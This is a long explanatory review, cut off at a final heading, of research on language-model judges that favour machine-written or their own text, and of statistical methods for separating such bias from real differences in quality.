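# Language-model judges that favour AI-generated text, and how to train judges that reject it

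## How language models judge text, and what counts as bias

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. An LLM judge is a language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. Researchers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, examiners have begun to try them on school essays, and AI developers use their judgments to train new models. One concern is that these judges favour AI-generated text. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between human and machine descriptions of the same products and research papers. The models mostly chose the machine version, and did so more often than people did. Whether this preference is a fault depends on the standard used to assess the judge.

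### Three ways to ask for a verdict

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Most research on bias uses one of three formats.

In the simplest format the judge sees one text and a scale. A prompt might read:

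> Here is a short essay on why bread rises: [essay]. Explain in two sentences how accurate and clear it is, then give it a mark from 1 to 10.

The judge returns a brief comment and a score, such as 7. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the method its name, used this kind of scale and pointed out its weaknesses. A judge may miss small differences between two texts when it scores them separately, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

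A pairwise judgment avoids the scale altogether:

> Here are two essays on why bread rises. Essay A: [essay]. Essay B: [essay]. Which one explains it better? Reply with A, B or "tie".

The judge outputs a single letter or the word "tie". Some researchers remove the tie option to force a choice. The drawback of this format is the number of comparisons it requires, since ten texts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

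The third format adds a rubric, a list of criteria against which the judge scores the text. In one version, which Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the prompt describes what each mark from 1 to 5 means and the judge picks the description that fits best. In another the criteria are yes-or-no statements:

> Criterion: the essay states that yeast gives off carbon dioxide. Does the essay below meet it? Return {"met": true} or {"met": false}. [essay]

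Ordinary software then adds up the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses a medical benchmark of this type, HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a weight that the judge never sees. Some criteria describe faults, and a response that meets one loses points.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while judging texts one at a time matters more in grading and feedback, which require an absolute score.

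### Why judges replaced human raters

Before LLM judges, automatic evaluation mostly relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference answer. These metrics work tolerably when there is roughly one right answer, but badly for essays or advice, where two good texts may share very little wording. Human raters can judge such texts, but they are slow and expensive.

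Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. They compared its verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public, and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which the humans agreed with one another. Later papers often cite this figure to justify using LLM judges. But the voters were comparing chatbots' answers with each other, so the figure doesn't show whether a judge treats human writing differently from machine writing.

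LLM judges have since become the main method of automatic evaluation, and public leaderboards now rely on them, as *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes. They are also used for more than testing chatbots. In *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), Li, Tan and colleagues report their growing use in peer review at leading AI conferences, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites work that applies them to nationwide school-leaving essays.

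### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showing each pair to each judge model in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so on 24%.

Those models are old, but some newer ones have the same problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 908 pairs of news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) showed an order effect. Shown each pair in both orders, the model chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same material. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertising, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable order effect in either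 test condition.

Layout also affects verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed the source article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When judges had to choose one summary, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped with the order. They suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell two texts apart. This fits the finding, summarised in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that the bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

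Scoring texts one at a time does not fully remove position bias, because a rubric is itself a list of options. Xu and colleagues rotated the five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position about 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B, scoring news summaries, picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%.

The standard precaution for pairs is to judge each one twice, with the texts swapped. Conventions differ on what to do when the two verdicts conflict:

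- Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same text wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie.
- Pombal and colleagues let a win in one order and a tie in the other stand as a win.
- Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, average the two verdicts, so that a conflict gives each text half a point.

Swapping the order of the texts cancels the advantage of a favoured position, but it can also make a judge with a strong position bias look more even-handed about authorship than it is. A judge that always picks the first text will pick each text exactly 50% of the time, whatever it would have chosen on content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found a partial case of this when reanalysing data from Laurito and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the cases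 where both orders gave the same answer.

Length bias is a tendency to choose the longer text because it is longer. The clearest demonstration comes from Zheng and colleagues, who took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version for 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 did for 9%. Zarei and colleagues studied natural texts and found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% when all summaries were held to the same length budget. This evidence is less clear, because a longer summary may contain more and human readers also tend to rate longer summaries higher, so some of the 74% could be sound judgment. When the machine text is also the longer one, a raw win rate cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for machine writing.

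### Own text, related text, machine text

Suppose GPT-4 compares an essay by a human with one by GPT-4 and picks the second. If quality wasn't the reason, at least three tendencies could explain the choice, and researchers have often conflated them.

The judge might favour its own text (self-preference), text from related models, or machine text in general. The second case is the vaguest, because models can be related in several ways. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models in the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, from models related by inheritance, where developers build one model out of another or train it on the other's outputs. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell which models are related by inheritance.

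An experiment with a single judge and a single generator (the model that writes the text) cannot separate these, but crossing several judges with several generators helps. Żatuchin did this with the data of Laurito and colleagues, in which five models serve in both roles. Some generators write text that every judge likes, and some judges favour machine text from any source. After allowing for both effects, Żatuchin estimated that judges favoured their own model's text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than people did. In these data, then, the preference for machine text is almost entirely shared across judges. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the design could not have detected an own-model effect much below three or four points.

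Other settings do show self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges passed program code that objectively fails a test. To separate bias from general leniency, they divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failing code by the rate at which it passed failing code from unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

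Measuring whether judges favour texts from their own model family needs similar care. Awuni and colleagues used four model families and never showed a judge its own output. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's texts gave the Qwen and Yi judges an identical bias of 7.6 points, and put all four families between 3.4 and 8.4. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's texts with its support for other texts made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look neutral, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

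### Defining machine-text preference

The third tendency, a lean towards machine text in general, is the main subject from here on. It needs a reference judgment, meaning a standard to compare the judge with: expert ratings, the ratings of ordinary readers, or an answer that someone can check. The definition is a subtraction:

machine-text preference = (judge's rate of choosing the machine text) − (reference's rate of choosing the machine text)

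Take 100 invented pairs, each with one human and one machine text, where a judge and a panel of readers both pick a winner.

| | Readers chose machine | Readers chose human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose machine | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Judge chose human | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge's rate is 70% and the readers' rate is 62%, so the machine-text preference is +8 points. Comparing the judge with an even split would overstate its bias as 20 points, because the readers also chose the machine text more often than not. A rate of 50% is the right benchmark only when the reference splits evenly. If the readers had chosen the machine text 75 times, the same judge would have a preference of −5, a slight lean towards human text. A judge that picks the machine text only 45 times is still biased towards it by 25 points if the reference picks it 20 times.

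The +8 does not show how often the judge and readers disagree. They disagree on 22 pairs in the table, 15 in one direction and 7 in the other, and +8 is the difference. A judge that disagreed with the readers on 40 pairs, 20 each way, would have a preference of zero and still be a poor judge. The sample is also small. With these counts from 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +17 points, so the data would not rule out an unbiased judge.

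How researchers handle ties and which reference they use can both change the measured preference for machine text considerably. Suppose a judge saw 100 pairs in both orders, chose the machine text both times on 50, the human text both times on 10, and changed its choice with the order on 40. Counting each of those 40 as half a win gives 70%, while dropping them gives 50 out of 60, or 83%. If experts had chosen the machine text in only 30 of the same 100 pairs, the preference measured against theirs would be +40 points (70% minus 30%), with no change in the judge. A figure for machine-text preference therefore means little without a named reference. Unless researchers also hold the quality of the two texts fixed, the figure shows error only to the extent that the reference tracks quality.

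### Perplexity, post-training and reward models

Three further ideas come up in explanations of the preference and in attempts to remove it.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a given model to predict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the text's actual tokens, reversing the sign, and taking the exponential. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probability was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, giving perplexities of about 2 and 4. Text with low perplexity is easy for that particular model to predict, but it isn't necessarily good, since stock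 phrases are easy to predict too.

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues the text it receives, into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good answers, and then train it on preferences. People or an LLM judge compare two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

Developers often use a reward model in this second step. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number for quality. It trains on pairs of answers with a known winner and learns to give the winner the higher number. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores each answer alone, so the order of presentation cannot bias it. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that raise the number. An LLM judge can pick the winners in the pairs that train the reward model, or its rubric marks can serve as the reward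 directly.

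## What direct comparisons of human and machine text have found

The most direct way to measure machine-text preference is to have a judge choose between a human text and a machine text about the same item, such as a product or a research paper. Researchers have done this with advertisements, abstracts, summaries, stories and sections of papers. Most of the judges chose the machine text more than half the time. But two experiments that also had human readers found no such preference, and two that found a strong preference had no human readers for comparison.

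### Product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries

*AI-AI Bias* first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the journal *PNAS* published an expanded version in July 2025. Its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) are several generations old, so its numbers are now mostly history. Each model wrote its own version of a set of human texts. Then each model judged every writer's versions against the human originals, in both orders. The writers had different material to work from in each of the three sets:

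- For 109 products from an online shop, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features without any sales prose. The writer saw this list and the product's title. The judge had to recommend one of the two products.
- For 100 research papers, the writer saw the whole paper except the abstract. It also got a length limit, because without one the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. The judge chose which paper to include in a literature review.
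- For 250 films released before 2013, the writer saw only the title and year, and had to rely on what it had learned in training. The human summaries came from Wikipedia. The judge recommended one film to buy.

These prompts were for choosing a product, paper or film, not the better-written text. Both texts in each pair described the same item, so a judge that keeps choosing the machine-written version is judging the item by how its description is written.

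As a human baseline, 13 research assistants (six for each set) made the same choices without knowing who had written each text. They saw only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Texts | Machine writer | Assistants chose machine | Judges chose machine | Machine-text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
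| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For products, the assistants and the judges leaned in opposite directions. For abstracts and films, the assistants also tended to prefer GPT-4's text, but less than the judges did.

The human rates are probably a little too low for a fair comparison with the judges' rates, which leave out answers with no clear choice. The assistants could answer "no preference", and the raw counts in the 2024 preprint show that these answers stayed in the total. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the assistants chose the machine text in 94 of 322 answers, which gives the reported 29%. Dropping their 42 "no preference" answers raises this to 34%. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the same correction raises the preprint's figure from 46% to 53%. The correction is much smaller than the gap for product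 descriptions, but the gap for abstracts was small to begin with.

The judges' rates are probably too low as well, because of position bias. Żatuchin rebuilt the published results from 21,828 valid choices in the public data, and every rate matched. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, the order of the texts alone decided a median of 40% of items. The film results also look unreliable, because GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs with the same prompts and chose the machine version 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Its invalid answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500 across those runs.

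One possible explanation for the product result is hype. Laurito and colleagues noticed early on that the models' descriptions were overstated, and in the preprint they tried a second writing prompt that no longer asked for a description attractive to buyers. The verdicts hardly changed, with GPT-4 choosing its own descriptions 87% of the time instead of 88%. The smallest judge tested in the preprint, Qwen1.5-4B, chose the AI-written text 50% to 56% of the time across all the comparisons. This near-even split isn't good evidence of neutrality, because the model also chose the first-listed product 68% of the time.

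In the preprint, the team called the product result a clear case of discrimination against humans but the abstract result inconclusive, because the models might write better abstracts. They made a broader claim in the published version. Yu (2025) objected to it in the same journal, arguing in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the human texts might be less polished, so part of the preference could reflect real quality. Yu also doubted that "identity" was the right word, because the judges might be reacting to surface style without recognising an AI author.

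Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions, and that academics put a lot of work into abstracts. Mainly, they argued that they count as bias only the excess over human preference, which already subtracts any preference for polish that people share. This is right, but it relies heavily on the preferences of 13 assistants. On identity, they largely accepted the alternative description, but replied that prose style is still bad evidence about a product. That argument is weaker for papers because, as the preprint acknowledged, the style of an abstract is a sample of how the paper itself is written.

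### Summaries that share few words

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment to study when the preference appears. They collected 6,744 machine summaries of articles from two standard datasets, one of them made up of news stories. Nine models compared these with the human summaries, producing over 94,000 judgments. The judges were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), apart from GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public. To limit length bias, the researchers used only the 562 articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words, and requested machine summaries of about 100 words. Each pair was judged in both orders, and the result counted as a tie unless the judge chose the same summary both times.

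For each pair, Fang and colleagues measured how much wording the two summaries shared. Their score averages two ROUGE and two BLEU measures. If the human summary is "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks", the machine summary "The council closed the bridge when inspectors reported damage" scores fairly high because it repeats the first five words. "Cracks forced officials to shut the crossing" scores much lower, though it describes the same event.

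The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. They chose the machine summary most often when the two summaries shared few words. As overlap rose, more of the verdicts were ties, in which the judge picked whichever summary came first, or whichever came last. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the machine summary less than 25% of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5. Only the smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B, did not follow this pattern.

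Part of this result is unavoidable, since judges tend to choose by the order in which the texts appear when the two are nearly identical. The cases with low overlap are more informative, and in those the judges consistently picked the machine's text. Even there, the overlap score can't separate wording from content, since a summary with few matching words may also report different facts.

Ordinary machine summaries never reached an overlap of 0.55 with the human summary, so Fang and colleagues got higher scores by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. At high overlap, judges were therefore often comparing a human summary with a paraphrase of it. The preference could have faded there because the content matched as well as the wording.

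The judges preferred machine summaries to human ones even when the machine summaries came from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, which suggests that they were not rewarding skill alone. The experiment shows that this preference was consistent and under which conditions it appeared, but it cannot show how often the judges were wrong because no human readers took part.

### Sections of research papers

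*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), by a team based mainly at Meta, reports the most recent test, which uses much stronger models than earlier ones. The team removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from published computer science papers. A model then read the rest of the paper and wrote the missing section at about the original length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge, in every combination.

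In the pairwise comparison, the judge saw the rest of the paper and both versions of the section, with an instruction not to assume that either was the original. It had to give its reasoning before choosing the better version. Each pair appeared in both orders and counted as a tie if the verdict changed. The model's section won between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and judge.

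Scoring with a rubric did not help, and the machine version scored higher than the published one every time. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for producing a rubric suited to each paper and section, with four to six weighted criteria. A judge scored each version from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and software calculated a weighted average and deducted points for missing the target length.

That 100% needs careful reading for two reasons. First, it counts only wins, so a score of 7.1 against 7.0 counts as much as 9 against 3. Second, the rubric had to name the specific claims, methods and results that a strong section of that paper must convey, so it tended to become a long checklist of the paper's contents. As Li and colleagues point out, a section that is a miniature of the whole paper scores well on such a list, while a section whose human author deliberately left the details for later scores badly.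 The result therefore reflects how models write rubrics as much as how they apply them.

The sample appears to be only 52 sections from the 13 papers with the highest writing scores, because the lowest and highest pairwise win rates exactly match 33 and 44 wins out of 52. If so, the 95% interval for the lowest rate is about 50% to 75%, or somewhat wider because each paper supplied four sections.

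A bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues assume the published section is the better one. No human readers compared the two versions in this test. The team picked the 13 papers by having another model, Muse Spark 1.1, score 400 papers for writing quality, so the evidence that these papers are unusually well written also comes from a language model. The assumption is reasonable for published work, and the team built a method of learning better rubrics on it. The test shows that current judges choose the other version over the published one, but not how many of those choices a panel of researchers would agree with.

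### Stories and feedback scored one at a time

Some experiments have human ratings but no matched pairs. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human and machine stories answered different prompts. A panel of 115 people gave 441 ratings on 11 qualities, such as novelty and fluency, each from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories on the same scales.

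People saw little difference between the human and machine stories, rating the machine stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. Llama rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 measures and gave every machine story full marks on six.

Statistical significance exaggerates the contrast between Llama and the people, because Llama's scores varied so little. In raw points, Llama's gap between machine and human stories was larger than the people's on nine of the 11 qualities, including novelty (0.70 points against 0.15). On overall creativity the gaps were almost equal, at 0.10 for Llama and 0.11 for the people, but Llama's could not have been larger because it gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5.

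The human ratings also have a weakness. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so some raters were probably judging human plots in machine prose. This would hide differences of style that Llama might have detected. Given these limits, the experiment supports the claim that this one judge prefers machine text, but it doesn't reliably show how strong the preference is.

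*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that LLM judges scored their own written feedback on students' work higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. Because the judges were rating their own output, the result may reflect self-preference as much as a general preference for machine text.

### Null and contrary results

The main opposing result also comes from summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise material from five datasets, which included very long documents and European legal texts. For each item, three crowd workers ranked the five machine summaries and a human one. The five models then ranked the same summaries, with each model's verdicts on its own summaries excluded.

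Crowd workers ranked the human summary above each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, and the judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. Relative to the crowd workers, the judges therefore had roughly no preference for machine text, or a slight preference against it. Excluding each model's verdicts on its own text doesn't explain this result, because the other four judges would still have shown any general preference for machine text.

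The scores on separate qualities are more mixed. Crowd workers and judges agreed that the human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source. But crowd workers preferred the GPT and Claude summaries on coherence, and the judges rated several models equal to or slightly better than the human writers on coherence or conciseness.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Fang and colleagues, whose judges almost never picked the human summary. Liu and colleagues used far larger judges and asked them to score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness as well as give an overall ranking, while Fang and colleagues asked only for the name of the best summary. Liu and colleagues' human summaries also came from mostly different datasets and may have been better. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and neither experiment varies them one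 at a time. Liu and colleagues' result deserves more weight on the question of bias because their experiment included human readers.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that models did not favour machine text when they judged literary style without authorship labels. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a French book that tells the same trivial anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote a plain version of the anecdote in 30 of those styles, and 556 people and 13 models chose whether its version or Queneau's, in English translation, better matched the named style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, about 6 points less often than people did (55.3%).

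Haverals and Martin also added author labels to the passages for some of the participants and models. With correct labels, the models' rate of choosing GPT-4's text fell to 29.8%, and with swapped labels it rose to 64.1%. The difference was 34 points for the models and 14 points, in the same direction, for people. A second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, found a shift of 26 points. These models therefore judged text less favourably when it was labelled as AI-written. If judges favour machine text in unlabelled tests, an explicit preference for AI authors is unlikely to be the reason.

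The null result covers only whether a passage fits a style, and a text can fit a style without being good writing. Queneau's book is also famous, so the models may have seen it in training, which could have helped the human-written passages.

### Differences between tasks

The judges' preference for AI text, measured relative to that of human readers, ranges from about +50 points for GPT-4's product descriptions to slightly below zero for literary style and for the summaries in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Much of this range comes from variation in the human readers' choices. With GPT-4 as the writer, the gap between judges and human assistants in *AI-AI Bias* is 36 points wider for product descriptions than for abstracts. The assistants' choices account for 25 of those points and the judges' for 11. The judges liked GPT-4's text in all three sets, so product descriptions stand out mainly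 because the assistants did not like GPT-4's versions.

The question the judge is asked probably matters too. The strongest pairwise preferences appeared when the prompt gave no criterion beyond "better" or "recommend", and the two experiments that found no preference both asked about something more specific. But Li and colleagues' test used a very specific rubric and produced the most one-sided result of all. Criteria seem to help only if they describe what good human writers do.

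Results can depend just as much on who the readers are. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a model had revised them, so a judge's preference for the revised version often matches that of human readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared literary excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by prompted models. On writing quality, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts by odds of about eight to one, while the general readers favoured the models' excerpts, choosing them in 50% to 62% of trials depending on the model.

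## Separating bias from real differences in quality

A judge may keep choosing machine text because that text is better. Models write fluent, well-organised prose, and plenty of human writing is neither fluent nor well organised, so a fair judge could pick the machine version most of the time. Yu made this objection to *AI-AI Bias*, and it applies to every experiment that reports only how often the machine text won.

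The rate at which a judge prefers its own answers can be a misleading measure of bias, because those answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers with the writers' names hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. The other seven judges ranked Opus 5's answers about second on average, so they mostly agreed with it.

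To separate bias from quality, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with checkable answers, other judges' verdicts, human ratings, or the judge's own verdicts on equally good texts. Most of these methods come from research on self-preference, where models wrote all the texts, so they need some adjustment to measure a preference for machine text over human text.

### Checkable answers

The cleanest test uses questions with a right answer, such as maths problems. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias on such questions as:

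bias = (how often the judge votes for its own answer) − (how often its own answer is the better one)

Suppose a judge's answers are better than a rival's on 70 of 100 questions and worse on the other 30. The judge votes for itself on 63 of the 70 and 12 of the 30. It gives itself 75 votes when it deserved 70, a bias of 5 percentage points. The bias is this small only because the 12 undeserved votes are partly offset by 7 deserved votes that the judge gave to its rival. The undeserved votes are more worrying, so studies often report them separately, as a share of the questions where the judge's own answer was worse. Here that share is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

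The method assumes that the answer key is right and that correctness is all that matters, which rules out most essays and stories.

### How guessing can look like favouritism

Even with a perfect answer key, that 40% may not be favouritism. A judge that could not solve a maths problem may also fail to recognise the right solution. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, and the usual measure will record this as 50% undeserved self-preference.

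Roytburg and colleagues correct for this by checking how the judge treats someone else's wrong answer:

1. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. They find a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than that reference answer.
3. They show the judge the third model's answer next to the reference answer, and record the probability that it votes for the worse one.
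4. They subtract this from the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer against the same reference.
5. They average the differences over all such questions and test whether the average is above zero.

If a judge votes for its own bad answers 45% of the time and for other models' bad answers 42% of the time, its self-preference is 3 percentage points rather than 45.

The team reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments no bias remained, or the judge leaned against itself, and about half of the reported values lost statistical significance. Individual results varied a lot:

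| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Competition maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge test | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

The 89.6% appears to be an average of percentage reductions, in which a value that turned negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The average can therefore be high even if some judges remain biased. Llama 3.3 70B kept over a third of its measured self-preference, and the larger Qwen models favoured themselves on several tasks. Some samples are also tiny, such as the 20 maths problems used for the Qwen2.5 72B result.

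One worry about the correction is that two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees. Using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer produced similar but noisier results. Open-ended tasks had no answer key, so other language models judged which answer was worse.

The study covers only self-preference, but guessing can distort measurements of machine-text preference in the same way. If experts choose the human text in 83 of 100 pairs, a judge that picks at random will choose the machine text about 50 times, compared with the experts' 17. Its measured machine-text preference is then about +33 points, even though it doesn't favour machine text. A similar control would have the judge compare a strong human text first with a weaker machine text and then with an equally weak human text. Only the difference between the rates at which it chooses the two weaker texts would count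 as a preference for machine writing.

Guessing can't explain everything, because it only moves a judge's choices towards 50/50. In *AI-AI Bias*, the judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while the human assistants mostly chose the human-written ones. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that wide means the human draft almost never wins.

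### Other judges as the standard

When no answer key exists, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues calculate:

rank bias = (average rank the other judges give an answer) − (rank its own model gives it)

A positive number means that the model ranks its answer closer to first than the others do. All eight judges had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Since each place corresponds to one of seven competitors, the same figures also show how often each model's answers would have won under the other judges' rankings:

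| Judge | Own answer wins, by its own ranking | By the other judges' rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 points |

Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but most of that reflects the quality of its answers, while the other judges ranked Sol's answers about average. Ansari and colleagues also count the Qwen result as self-preference. That seems less certain, because random ranking can distort this measure too. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers 4.5th on average, which is too high for a model whose answers usually come seventh. Random ranking would lower the positions that Opus 5 and Terra give their own answers and would hardly change Sol's, so it can't explain the results for those three models.

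Awuni and colleagues give the algebra for pairwise judgments. They split the support that a judge's model family gives to a candidate's family into parts:

support = 0.5 + (candidate's general strength) + (this judge's special affinity for the candidate)

With four families, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three gives 4/3 × (strength + affinity). In their data this figure correlated at 0.95 with strength, which is why it exaggerated the Qwen family's bias. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × affinity, because the strength term cancels. As a check, they added human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to their statistical model, and the estimated affinity hardly changed.

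Sometimes the apparent bias disappears. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections above other models' selections by the largest margin of any judge, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After allowing for quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings, the study found no significant self-preference.

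Comparing judges with each other can reveal a bias only if the other judges don't share it, because any shared preference cancels out. Żatuchin found that the preference for machine text in *AI-AI Bias* was almost entirely shared, so this method would have missed it. The comparison also cannot show which judge is right. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed a review by doctors, who might side with Sol.

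### Pairs matched for quality

A further option is to use only pairs of equally good texts, so that an unbiased judge has no reason to favour either one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The measure is:

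self-preference = (rate of choosing its own answer in both orders) − (rate of choosing a given outside answer in both orders)

Self-preference is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answer, minus a baseline rate from pairs that contain none of its answers. Both rates come from pairs of equal quality. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias.

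The baseline corrects only for how often a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, although it is meant to remove the judge's general preferences in style. Each outside pair counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is by definition half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

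The matching is also rough. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the matching window of 0.25. When three experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were close calls.

A bias test that pairs human and machine texts of equal quality depends heavily on who decides that they are equal. If LLM judges that share a bias towards machine text choose the pairs, the human text in each pair will tend to be better. A judge with the same bias would then choose human and machine texts about equally often and look unbiased.

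### Human ratings and the *Play Favorites* regression

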